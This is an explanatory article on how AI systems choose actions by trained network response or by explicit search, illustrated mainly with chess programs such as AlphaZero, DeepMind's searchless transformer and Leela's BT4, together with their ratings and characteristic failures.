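# Learned intuition and explicit search as routes to high capability in AI

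## Choosing an action by trained response or by search

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can choose an action in two ways. It can pass a description of the situation through a trained neural network and take the action the network outputs, or it can generate possible futures, compare them, and choose the action that leads to the better ones. Writers on AI often call the first method intuition and the second search or planning, by analogy with a chess player who sees a good move at a glance and one who works out the variations. Much of the research comes from board games, where researchers can measure playing strength exactly and the rules make possible futures easy to compute. The same choice arises for robots, language models and programs that look for mathematical proofs.

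In the chess position after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, the start of the Ruy Lopez opening, White's bishop attacks the knight that guards Black's central pawn, and Black is to move. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, as a deep neural network and a search procedure that calls the network repeatedly. The network alone, without searching through future moves, already assigns a probability to each possible move. A table in the paper gives these probabilities for networks from two separate training runs. One network put 89.2% on 3...a6, a pawn move that attacks the bishop, and 5.5% on the knight move 3...Nf6. The other put 92.8% on 3...Nf6 and only 2.0% on 3...a6. Strong human players use both moves. The two networks differ because their training went differently.

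A search program builds a tree from the position. It generates the position after each of Black's moves, then the positions after each of White's replies. After 3...a6, for instance, White can take the knight or pull the bishop back to a4, and each choice opens up further moves for Black. The program compares the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards to a move. It cannot build the whole tree. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 35 legal moves per chess position and about 80 moves per game, which makes roughly 35^80 possible games, a number with more than 120 digits. Any search program therefore needs ways to skip moves and to stop early.

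### Networks and tree search

A forward pass is one run of a neural network from input to output. It takes a fixed number of steps, so the network uses as much computation on an obvious recapture as on the hardest position. A policy network maps a situation directly to probabilities over actions. A value network estimates how well a situation, or an action in it, will turn out; in chess, its output can range from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Both networks help make a large search tree manageable. A search can neglect moves with low probability under the policy network, and it can stop partway through a line and use the value network's estimate instead of playing out the game.

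AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had separate policy and value networks. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues merged them into one network with two outputs for its successor, AlphaGo Zero (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017), and AlphaZero has the same design. The names "policy network" and "value network" are still useful for the two functions.

A player is searchless if it chooses moves from network outputs and builds no tree of future moves at play time. It may still run its network several times, for example once on the position after each legal move, and choose the move with the best value. Searchless networks now play chess at master strength.

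Explicit search means generating and comparing possible futures at the moment of decision. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did this with alpha-beta search, which assumes best play from both sides and drops a branch once another is provably better. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grew out of judging a position by playing many random games from it. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) also reviews applications of the method outside games, in transportation, scheduling and security.

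In the AlphaGo Zero form of MCTS, one simulation goes as follows, and the program runs many simulations before it moves.

1. Select. The program starts at the current position and goes down the part of the tree that it has already built. At each position s it takes the move a with the highest value of Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)), a rule that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives in full. Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through that move, P is the probability from the policy network, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has taken the move, N(s) is the sum of those counts over all moves at s, and c is a constant.
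2. Expand. When the path reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds it, with one branch for each legal move.
3. Evaluate. A single forward pass on the new position supplies the policy probabilities for its branches and an estimate of its value.
4. Back up. The program carries that value back along the path, adds one to each visit count and updates each average Q.

After the last simulation, the program plays the root move with the most visits. It chooses by visit count rather than by average value because a move's average can be high when the search has tried only a few lines after it, while a high count means the search kept selecting that move as results came in.

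The network's probabilities determine which moves the search tries first, but the values that the search finds count for more as visits accumulate. Suppose that c is 1 and that 100 simulations have gone through the Ruy Lopez position above, 90 of them by 3...a6 and 5 by 3...Nf6. With the first network's probabilities, the bonus for 3...a6 is 0.892 × 10 / 91, or about 0.098, and the bonus for 3...Nf6 is 0.055 × 10 / 6, or about 0.092. The bonuses are almost equal even though the network gave 3...a6 about sixteen times the probability of 3...Nf6, so 3...Nf6 gets the next simulation if its average value is higher by as little as 0.01.

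AlphaGo's search evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a game that a small, fast policy played from there to the end. AlphaGo Zero dropped these games and used only the network's estimate.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) shows AlphaZero's search tree during a single decision, at intervals between a hundred simulations and a million. The position comes from a game against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. The search looked into the pawn move 30. c6, but AlphaZero eventually played 30. d5. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second in that match and Stockfish about 60 million, yet AlphaZero won, with 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network made up for the difference by directing the search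 to the promising lines.

The way the search combines its estimates may matter too. Alpha-beta search passes the value of one best line up to the root, so a large error in that estimate can decide the move. MCTS averages over many positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, argue that this averaging tends to cancel out a neural network's errors. That is a plausible reason why MCTS suits learned evaluations, though they do not test it separately.

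### Direct and amortized optimization

The contrast between the two components of AlphaZero has a general form, for which Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, uses the names direct and amortized optimization. Let U(s,a) stand for how good it is to take action a in situation s. Direct optimization takes each situation as it comes and solves

best(s) = the action a that maximizes U(s,a).

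Nothing carries over, and the next situation means a new maximization. Amortized optimization does its work in advance. It takes a function f with adjustable parameters θ, such as a neural network with its weights, and fits the parameters once, over a whole distribution D of situations:

θ = the parameters that minimize the average, for s drawn from D, of the distance between f(s; θ) and best(s).

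After training, the system chooses an action in any situation s by computing f(s; θ), which takes one forward pass. The direct problem has to be solved for an action in each new situation, whereas the amortized problem is solved once, for a set of parameters.

This version of the amortized objective needs a supply of situations with good answers attached, and Millidge regards getting that supply as the key difficulty. There is also a version without worked answers. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, sets it out for control problems:

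θ = the parameters that maximize the average, for s drawn from D, of U(s, f(s; θ)).

Here the training process scores the network's own choices and adjusts the parameters to raise the score. In practice, the system usually has to learn an estimate of U as well.

The difference between the two versions bears on Millidge's claim that, with unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best action, while an amortized one arrives at the best possible estimate of the solutions given its data. The claim is right for a network that learns from examples. If the data are the games of mediocre players, more computation makes the network copy those players more faithfully. The claim is less clearly right for a network that learns from the score, because it has no teacher whose limits it could inherit. If it were flexible enough, it would reach best(s) in every situation that D covers. However,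 real networks are limited in size and in the number of steps of a forward pass, and D may seldom or never include the situation in which the system has to act.

Amos adds that amortized models tend to work best when the solution is predictable from the situation and the range of situations is not too large. Chess seems to fit neither condition well, because shifting one pawn by one square can turn a winning move into a blunder, and very few positions from the middle of a game ever come up twice.

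Amortization is attractive because each answer takes little computation. In one of Amos's examples, a network that had learned to infer the hidden variables behind images of handwritten digits handled a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took about 8 seconds. In AlphaGo, one forward pass of the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging many games played out by the strong policy network, and Silver and colleagues report that it used 15,000 times less computation. These comparisons leave out training. If training takes T units of computation, a direct solution takes C, and a forward pass takes c, amortization saves computation overall only after about T / (C − c) decisions. A chess program that will play millions of games can easily reach that number, but for a problem that someone needs to solve only once, the computation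 needed for training may be reason enough to solve it directly.

To amortize a cost is to spread it out, as with a loan. The term came into this field from statistics, where inference means working out the probable causes of what one has observed. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) described algorithms for amortized inference, which do some computation beforehand so that they can answer a wide range of later queries quickly. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) asked whether people do something similar. They called standard inference algorithms "memoryless" because these algorithms repeat all the work when given the same question again.

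Their experiment told 146 people about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if the superior defected and 0.3 if the superior stayed loyal, and participants had to judge from partial information whether a particular officer had defected. One of the harder questions contained an easier one. When people answered the easier question first, their answers to it correlated with their answers to the harder one (0.28). In the reverse order there was no significant relation. A second experiment, with timed answers, found that people were also quicker at the harder question after they had done the easier one. The correlation is weak, and people in this experiment reused a single earlier answer, which is much less than fitting a function to a whole distribution of problems. But both save computation by reusing earlier work, and both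 risk bias. *Remembrance of Inferences Past* (2017) describes amortized inference as more efficient but somewhat biased, because an old answer may not quite fit the new question.

### Most systems do both

Few strong systems rely only on trained responses or only on search. A pure chess search would have no way to prioritize moves and would have to play every line to the end. AlphaZero's search is direct optimization because it builds a new set of comparisons for each position, but amortized estimates guide it at every step. Amos calls a model semi-amortized if it predicts a solution and also uses the objective while it runs, usually to improve the prediction step by step. AlphaZero broadly fits this description. Millidge holds that direct optimization, where it is used at all, is normally combined with amortization, and expects advanced AI to combine them too.

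Search can also train the network. AlphaZero's network learned its move probabilities from the results of searches, so a player that doesn't search during a game may still owe its strength to extensive search beforehand. "With or without search" is therefore ambiguous, and it helps to specify whether the search happens during training or when the system chooses an action.

### The Elo scale

Comparisons of playing strength in chess and Go usually come in Elo points. Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts their score against each other. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

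expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. For a lead of 230 points, 10^(−230/400) is about 0.27, and the expected score is 1/1.27, or 79%. Silver and colleagues give the same percentage for a gap of that size on AlphaGo's scale. Equal players expect 50%, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%.

The formula uses only differences between ratings, so a rating is meaningful only relative to the other players in the pool. Ratings from a tournament between programs can't be compared with those of human players unless enough games connect the two groups. The same rating gap can also mean different things in different games. Silver and colleagues note that the many draws in top-level chess compress its rating scale compared with Go or the Japanese game shogi.

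### One decision and many

Extended reasoning is easy to confuse with long-term coherence. Extended reasoning means spending many dependent steps of thought on one decision, as when a search runs a million simulations before a single move. Long-term coherence means keeping to one aim or plan across many successive decisions. A system can have either ability without the other. It might reason at length before every action and still abandon its project halfway through, or it might choose each action in one forward pass and still pursue the same aim for thousands of steps, because its training favours that aim in every situation it meets.

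*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) quotes the chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who saw a "very human sense of consistent purpose" in the program's games. The program has no component for storing a plan. It searches from the current position at each turn, and its apparent purpose can come from judging successive positions by the same standard. This is easier in chess than in most work because the board shows nearly everything that matters for the next move. In a research project or a business, much of what matters is not visible, so the system has to remember it or write it down. Strong play without search is therefore evidence about extended reasoning on single moves, but it does not settle whether a system could run a long project on trained responses alone.

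The evidence has to show how much of the work of search a system can do during training, and in which situations its trained response is worse than what a search would have found.

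## Master-strength chess from a network without search

A chess engine uses search to evaluate each legal move in a position. In principle, a network could learn to produce the same evaluations directly. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, evaluate billions of moves, and trained a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, to predict those evaluations from the position alone. The transformer plays at master strength, and so do the latest networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Whether these networks play at grandmaster strength is disputed.

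### Fifteen billion labelled moves

Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess in February 2023. They took every position from these games and removed duplicates, which left about 530 million. Stockfish then spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion scores. This would have taken one copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. The network learned from these scores, not from the moves that people had chosen. The team published the data as ChessBench.

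Stockfish measures an advantage c in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A formula from Lichess turns c into a win percentage:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · c)).

An advantage of one pawn (c = 100) converts to 59%, and an advantage of three pawns to 75%. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict which bin each move's value falls into, much as a language model chooses among possible next words. Each bin is about 0.8 percentage points wide, which in an even position is less than a tenth of a pawn. The training labels also gave some credit to neighbouring bins, so that small errors were penalised less than large ones. In a smaller trial, a network trained with these labels solved 82.0% of test puzzles, compared with 80.8% for a network that predicted the value as a single number.

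Each input was a string of 77 symbols encoding the 64 squares, the side to move, castling rights and a few counters, plus one symbol for the move under evaluation. The largest network had 270 million parameters in 16 layers, and its training made about 2.7 passes through the data.

### Three ways to choose a move

The action-value policy gives the network a position s together with one legal move a. The network returns a probability for each bin, and the program takes the average:

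Q(s,a) = the sum over all bins z of P(z | s,a) · z,

where z stands for the bin's win percentage. If the network puts 75% on a bin at 60% and 25% on a bin at 20%, for example, Q is 50%. The program runs the network once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest Q.

The state-value policy gives the network only positions. The program makes each legal move on its own board and passes the resulting position to the network. Because the opponent moves next, the program plays the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest value. This policy looks one move ahead and uses the rules of chess to determine each move's effect on the board. Under the action-value policy, the network has to work out that effect itself. Neither policy builds a search tree, so both are searchless.

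The imitation policy needs only one forward pass. The network learns to predict which move Stockfish rated best, and the program plays the move with the highest probability.

Ruoss and colleagues compared the three policies with a network of 9 million parameters and labels from a million games. The action-value policy solved 83.3% of test puzzles, the state-value policy 77.5% and the imitation policy 65.7%. But the same games yield about 30 times as many move values as positions. When each policy learned from 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value policies were equally strong, about 250 Elo points above the imitation policy. The action-value policy's advantage over the state-value policy thus came from having more data. The imitation policy probably did worse because its labels give only the best move, not whether the second-best is almost as good or loses the queen. Ruoss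 and colleagues suspect that training on Stockfish's evaluation of all the moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this.

### Results on Lichess and on puzzles

The 270-million-parameter network, with the action-value policy, played 174 blitz games against people on Lichess and reached a rating of 2895. In blitz, each side has only a few minutes for the whole game. The network's rating was 2299 in 228 games on the same site, nearly all against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution.

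The program gave the network some help during games. The input contains no earlier positions, so the network cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and end the game in a draw. The program therefore gave such moves a value of 50%. The network also sometimes played aimlessly in won positions, so when it put all of its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among them. This help could not create a winning position, but it may have saved some wins that the network would have failed to convert, so the Lichess ratings do not quite measure the network alone.

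Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among 11 programs, with 400 games for each pair. They set the 270-million-parameter network's rating at 2299 to match its rating against bots. Stockfish, with the settings that had produced the labels, was rated 2711, so the network had gained much of Stockfish's strength but far from all of it.

### Memorization, model size and data

The network can't have solved the puzzles just by recalling Stockfish evaluations from its training data. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in that data, and even if the network solved all of those from memory, it would still have solved about 95.3% of the others. Overlap is higher in ordinary games, where 14.7% of positions in a test set from a different month also appear in the training data. Most of these come from the first few moves, where there are few possible positions and many players follow the same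 openings.

Removing duplicate positions also gave the network less chance to memorize openings, because the starting position then counted no more than any other. When Ruoss and colleagues restored the natural frequencies, so that common openings recurred often in training, the small network's puzzle score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. The network evidently learned far more from varied positions than from repeated ones.

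These figures rule out recall of whole positions, but the network may still depend on the kinds of position that ordinary games produce. Ruoss and colleagues tested this with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start. The 9-million-parameter network has a rating of 2054 against bots in standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960. The pieces move the same way in both, so a player relying only on general principles should lose fewer rating points. The drop of about 500 points suggests that much of what the small network learned is tied to familiar arrangements of pieces. Ruoss and colleagues did not report this test for the larger networks, which might do better.

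Larger networks played better, with diminishing returns. In the tournament, the networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters had ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299. The first increase in size, about fifteenfold, gained 234 points, and the doubling after it gained 40. Large networks also needed enough data. With labels from only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, meaning that their predictions on new positions got worse as they fitted the training positions more closely. The overfitting stopped once Ruoss and colleagues used 100,000 games or more, and puzzle scores kept rising with the amount of data.

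Each layer can build on the results of the layer before it, so the number of layers limits how many successive steps a forward pass can make. Holding the number of parameters constant, Ruoss and colleagues found puzzle scores of 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Four layers did worse than two, so single training runs are evidently not very reliable, but there is no sign of a gain beyond 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether more scale alone would bring the network up to Stockfish's level.

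### Leela's stronger networks

Leela's developers train their networks mainly to guide a search, but the networks also play well without one. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, the Leela network T82 reached a rating of 2292 by playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability. That is level with DeepMind's largest network, though T82 uses one forward pass per move instead of about 30.

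In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) argued that a chess transformer needs a better representation of where the squares are. Transformers use attention to combine information from different parts of the input. Many language models weaken attention between distant words, which suits text but not chess, because a bishop in one corner can attack a piece in the opposite one. DeepMind's network learned a separate code for each place in its string of symbols and had to derive the relation between two squares from these codes. Monroe and Chalmers's network learned the relation between each pair of squares directly. Their largest network reached a rating of 2347 with one forward pass per move, using about a thirtieth of the computation of DeepMind's.

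Monroe and Chalmers also looked for positions that the network judged better than a search engine did. In a game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela had set up a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. The network gave a 92.8% probability to the only move that draws and rated a draw as the most likely result. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own side as seven pawns ahead, and it continued to evaluate the position as winning for more than a hundred moves. The game was drawn. A search of limited depth can keep finding harmless continuations, none of which shows that progress is impossible. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to illustrate the point, so it does not show how often a network's judgement beats a long search.

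*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) developed the design further. Its network adjusts attention between squares according to the whole position. In one part of the network, attention follows many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves near the end. In trials with small networks, this adjustment added 83 Elo points compared with the simplest method. The full network has 191 million parameters and learned from games that Leela played against itself using search. Its policy output learned to predict how the search divided its visits among the moves, so it was trained on a full distribution over moves, which DeepMind's imitation policy lacked.

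The released network is known as BT4. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) identify it as the network that Monroe and colleagues rated, because the dimensions and puzzle score match. Miłosz and colleagues also describe a Leela transformer whose name and dimensions fit T82, but Ruoss and colleagues call T82 a convolutional network, the older design that AlphaZero used.

The table compares the searchless results. The BT4 figures come from Monroe and colleagues, who ran their own tournament and fixed the rating of DeepMind's largest network at 2299. The other figures come from Ruoss and colleagues.

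| Network | Forward passes per move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy | 1 | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value | one per legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| DeepMind, 9 million parameters | one per legal move | 2025 | 88.9% |
| DeepMind, 136 million | one per legal move | 2259 | 94.5% |
| DeepMind, 270 million | one per legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela T82, policy | 1 | 2292 | 88.6% |
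| Leela T82, value | one per legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela BT4, policy | 1 | 2374 | 93.5% |
| Leela BT4, value | one per legal move | 2466 | 97.2% |

BT4 leads DeepMind's largest network by 75 rating points with one forward pass, for an expected score of about 61%, and uses about 1/56 of the computation per move. The margin of error on each rating in that tournament is a little under 40 points, so this lead is probably real but could be small. BT4's value output leads by 167 points, which is clearly beyond the margin of error. A convolutional Leela network of almost the same size reached a rating of only 2096 with its policy output, so the change of architecture accounts for much of the progress.

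### Self-play without search

BT4 learned by imitating a search, and Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why this prepares it poorly for playing without one. The number of visits a search gives a move is only a rough guide to how well the move works for a player that can't search afterwards. A searchless player also makes different mistakes from the search it imitated, so it reaches positions that its training games rarely contained.

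In August 2026 they reported an attempt to fix both problems by having BT4 play against itself without search. In each of about 2,000 training steps the network made one move in each of 1,024 games. Write v(s) for the score that the network expects for the player to move in position s, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A move from s to s′ then has the advantage

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s).

If the player expected 0.50 before the move and the opponent expects only 0.45 after it, A is 0.05, and the training step raises the probability of that move. With nothing to restrain it, this process soon repeats whatever looks best. In one run the network came to put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence for the first four half-moves of the game. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty, with weight β:

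β · the sum over legal moves a of π₀(a) · log(π₀(a) / π(a)),

where π₀(a) is the original network's probability for the move and π(a) the new one's. The penalty grows large if the new network abandons a move that the original thought promising, so the network keeps trying such moves. They call this prior-directed exploration.

The best version gained 16.6 Elo points over BT4, with a margin of error of 8.3. In a direct match of 1,000 games it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321, a score of 52%. Miłosz and colleagues acknowledge that even this may overstate the gain, because they picked the highest rating from many variants. Reversing the roles of the two networks in the penalty worked about equally well.

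The puzzles that BT4 got wrong help explain why the gain was small. At 71% of the positions where it chose a wrong move, the right move was its second choice, and training corrected 29% of these. Training corrected none of the 390 positions where BT4 had given the right move a probability below 5%. The network can only learn from moves it tries, so this kind of self-play mostly reorders moves near the top of its list. Two thousand steps is also very little training compared with what produced BT4, so the result does not show how much a longer run could gain.

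A higher puzzle score does not always mean stronger play. In a separate trial, Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 directly on puzzle solutions for the same number of steps. It solved 96.8% of new puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. Unlike most positions in a game, puzzles always contain a winning idea. The table shows a milder mismatch, with T82's policy rated almost the same as DeepMind's largest network despite solving 6.8 percentage points fewer puzzles. DeepMind's 95.4% is thus good evidence of tactical skill but weaker evidence of strength in whole games.

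### The comparison against a weakened Stockfish

Badanin's *CHSM8* (October 2026) introduced a chess network that follows written instructions about style and independently tested other public networks for comparison, including DeepMind's. Each DeepMind network played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish that deliberately makes mistakes and has a nominal rating of 2000. The resulting ratings were 2403 for the network with 9 million parameters, 2584 for the one with 136 million and 2505 for the one with 270 million.

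The middle-sized network has the highest rating, but the method is not precise enough to establish that it is the strongest. If S is a network's score against the weakened Stockfish, its rating is 2000 + 400 · log₁₀(S / (1 − S)). By this formula, 2505 corresponds to a score of about 95% and 2584 to about 97%. Because these scores are close to perfect, a difference of about 18 game points in 1,000 games produces the 79-point rating gap. A single opponent with deliberate weaknesses may also suit some players better than others. Badanin found that two of his own networks rated below two rivals on this scale but beat both in direct matches.

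Badanin fitted one rating per player to all 64,746 games in his study at once. The three DeepMind networks, from smallest to largest, were rated 2321, 2431 and 2418, and the difference between the two larger ones was within the margin of error. The DeepMind networks never played each other in this study, so it is only weak evidence against the ranking that Ruoss and colleagues found. BT4 is missing from the comparison because Badanin could not get Leela's engine to run reliably on his computers. He also notes that his ratings are not equivalent to those of Lichess or FIDE, the international chess federation.

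### Is it grandmaster strength?

Ruoss and colleagues describe play at 2895 on Lichess as grandmaster level, but say this currently holds only against human opponents. Later papers often drop the qualification. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) applies the label to both DeepMind's and Leela's transformers. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists the 2895 beside ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search, although those two ratings come from games between engines under quite different conditions. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the label for BT4 and report that it won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. Those wins are limited evidence of grandmaster strength. A player only 200 points stronger than the opponent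 has an expected score of about 76%, and would win five games in a row about a quarter of the time if there were no draws.

FIDE awards the grandmaster title for results in slow over-the-board games, and normally requires a rating of 2500 and strong tournament performances. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" because they think it "outruns the evidence". They note that ratings depend on the pool of opponents, and that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings for players of the same strength. For example, DeepMind's largest network, with the same weights, has ratings of 2299 against bots on Lichess, 2418 and 2505 on Badanin's two scales, and 2895 against people.

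Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap of almost 600 points between people and bots on Lichess:

- People usually resign when they are clearly losing, while bots play on. The network sometimes fails to finish off a won game, and only an opponent who plays on can profit from that.
- Few people on Lichess play against bots, so the two groups have little contact and their rating scales can drift apart.
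- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, and bots punish them more reliably than people do.

The paper does not measure how much each reason contributes. The difference between the two rating scales must be part of the explanation, because Stockfish, with the settings that produced the labels, is rated only 2713 against bots. If the scales were the same, the network's 2895 would place it above Stockfish, which was 412 points stronger in the tournament. The program let Stockfish finish many won games, which should reduce the resignation effect.

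There is also good evidence for the tactical explanation. Chess masters who reviewed the network's games found an aggressive style, with frequent sacrifices that set opponents difficult problems but were not always sound. In one game the network gave up a piece to expose the enemy king. The sacrifice was incorrect by Stockfish's evaluation, but the human opponent had to play precisely to gain an advantage and blundered six moves later. When the network lost to a bot, the cause was usually a single tactical blunder that the bot refuted. If the tactical explanation is right, part of the network's 2895 rating reflects how hard it is for a person to refute a doubtful sacrifice with only a few minutes on the clock.

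"Master" is a safer description than "grandmaster". Even if 400 points of the Lichess rating were due to the online pool, about 2500 would remain, well above the 2300 that FIDE requires for its FIDE Master title. Grandmaster strength in blitz is plausible, especially for BT4, which beats DeepMind's network, though no one has reported its rating in a human pool. Miłosz and colleagues point out that no one has tested any of these networks at classical (slow) time controls. Results there could well be lower, because the network can't use the extra time, while a human opponent would have several minutes to look for the flaw in a sacrifice.

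## Where chess networks fail without search

The master-strength networks still play well below the best search programs, and researchers have traced several of their weaknesses to specific causes. In some positions, a forward pass is too short to calculate a long sequence of moves. In others, the training labels, the input or the choice of training positions left out something the network needed. Search during play helps with some of these weaknesses much more than with others.

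### Long forced wins

In a forced mate in five, the player to move can deliver checkmate on the fifth move whatever the opponent replies. Miłosz and colleagues measured how often Leela's BT4 completes such mates with one forward pass per move. They used 20,000 positions for each mate length up to four moves, and 4,465 positions with a mate in five. BT4 solved a position only if every move it chose kept the forced mate, and any move that did so counted as correct.

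| Length of the mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The completion rate declines partly because longer mates require more correct moves. But the first move also gets harder to find. The right first move in a mate in five leaves a mate in four. If BT4 completes those at its usual rate of 77.2%, its 58.0% completion rate for mates in five implies that it finds the first move about 75% of the time (0.580 / 0.772). The same calculation gives 83% for mates in four, 94% for mates in three and 99% for mates in two. If the first move were always as easy to find as in a mate in two, BT4 would complete about 96% of the mates in five. These estimates are rough because the mate in four left over from a longer one may not be typical.

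The fixed length of a forward pass may explain some of the difficulty with long mates, but not all of it. Each extra move multiplies the number of replies to check, while the network has the same number of layers for every position. Yet self-play training by Miłosz and colleagues raised BT4's score on mates in four to about 81% without adding any layers. Long mates are also probably rarer than short ones in the training games, which could add to the difficulty.

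BT4 occasionally misses even a mate in one. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines a position in which White's queen can mate by capturing on h7. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture on g7. Lin and colleagues altered the network's internal activity and traced the mistake to features that put too much weight on defensive concerns around the pawn on g2. A program that tried each legal move would have found the mate immediately.

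### Won positions without a plan

When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score in centipawns. Ruoss and colleagues converted all these reports to a win percentage of 100%, so a mate in one and a mate in twenty got the same label. Other overwhelming positions also fall in the top bin, which covers roughly 99.2% to 100%. When several moves share that bin, their predicted values are almost no help in identifying which one brings the end of the game closer.

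Ruoss and colleagues give an example from a blitz game between their 9-million-parameter network, playing White, and a person rated 2145. White could force mate in three by moving a knight to h6 with check, or in five by moving a knight to d6 with check. Both moves belong in the top bin, and the network chose the slower one.

That choice did no harm, since a player who followed it up correctly would still win. But on the next turn, the network receives the new position with no record of its last move or the mate that move began, and again several moves have values near 100%. It may choose one that starts a different mate, and on the following turn one that starts a third. Each choice can preserve the win without bringing it nearer. Stockfish avoids this by counting the moves left until mate, so a mate in five has to become a mate in four on the next move.

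Delay is dangerous because every extra move is another chance to go wrong. If a network had a 1% chance of throwing away the win on each move, 30 unnecessary moves would raise that chance to about 26%. For this reason, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish's search to choose among the network's top moves in such positions, so that the program would keep to one strategy from move to move.

If the training labels had scored a mate in three slightly higher than a mate in five, the network could have learned to prefer the shorter one, which might have solved much of the problem without search. Miłosz and colleagues describe BT4 as already strong at finishing decided games, so a searchless player doesn't have to be indecisive in this way.

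### Draws by repetition

DeepMind's network receives only the current board, so it assigns the same values to identical boards from two games, even if one game is one move away from a draw by threefold repetition and the other is not. More training cannot fix this, because the input doesn't include the earlier positions.

During games, the program corrects only the move that would complete the third repetition. Suppose a losing opponent checks the network's king from two squares in turn, and the king steps back and forth. By the time the program detects the danger, every other king move may lose. To escape, the network would have had to choose a different square some moves earlier, which requires a record of the game and some look-ahead. Leela's and AlphaZero's networks receive earlier positions as input, so they have at least the record.

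Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a similar network for *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, and it had the same weakness. It drew 5% of its games in a tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish, which drew between 1% and 3% of theirs. It drew much more often on Lichess. The researchers suggest that the tournament figure was low because Stockfish can detect and avoid a coming repetition.

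### Unfamiliar positions

In that study, published in October 2025, Mészáros and colleagues mainly wanted to test a network on positions that could not have occurred in its training data. They started with the ChessBench positions and removed about 2.5 million that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to imitate Stockfish's best move. The program let the network choose illegal moves, so they could test how well it had learned the rules separately from how well it played.

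The table gives the share of moves that were legal, the share that matched Stockfish's first choice, and the share that were among its top ten. The freely shuffled starting positions in the second-to-last row do not have to follow Chess960's restrictions on the king and bishops.

| Positions | Legal | First choice | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
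| Puzzles with unseen combinations of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Freely shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Kings, rooks and up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

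The network almost always played legal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles. Its only illegal moves came in four positions, where it moved a pinned piece and exposed its own king to check. This error was rare, since 342 of the puzzles had a pinned piece.

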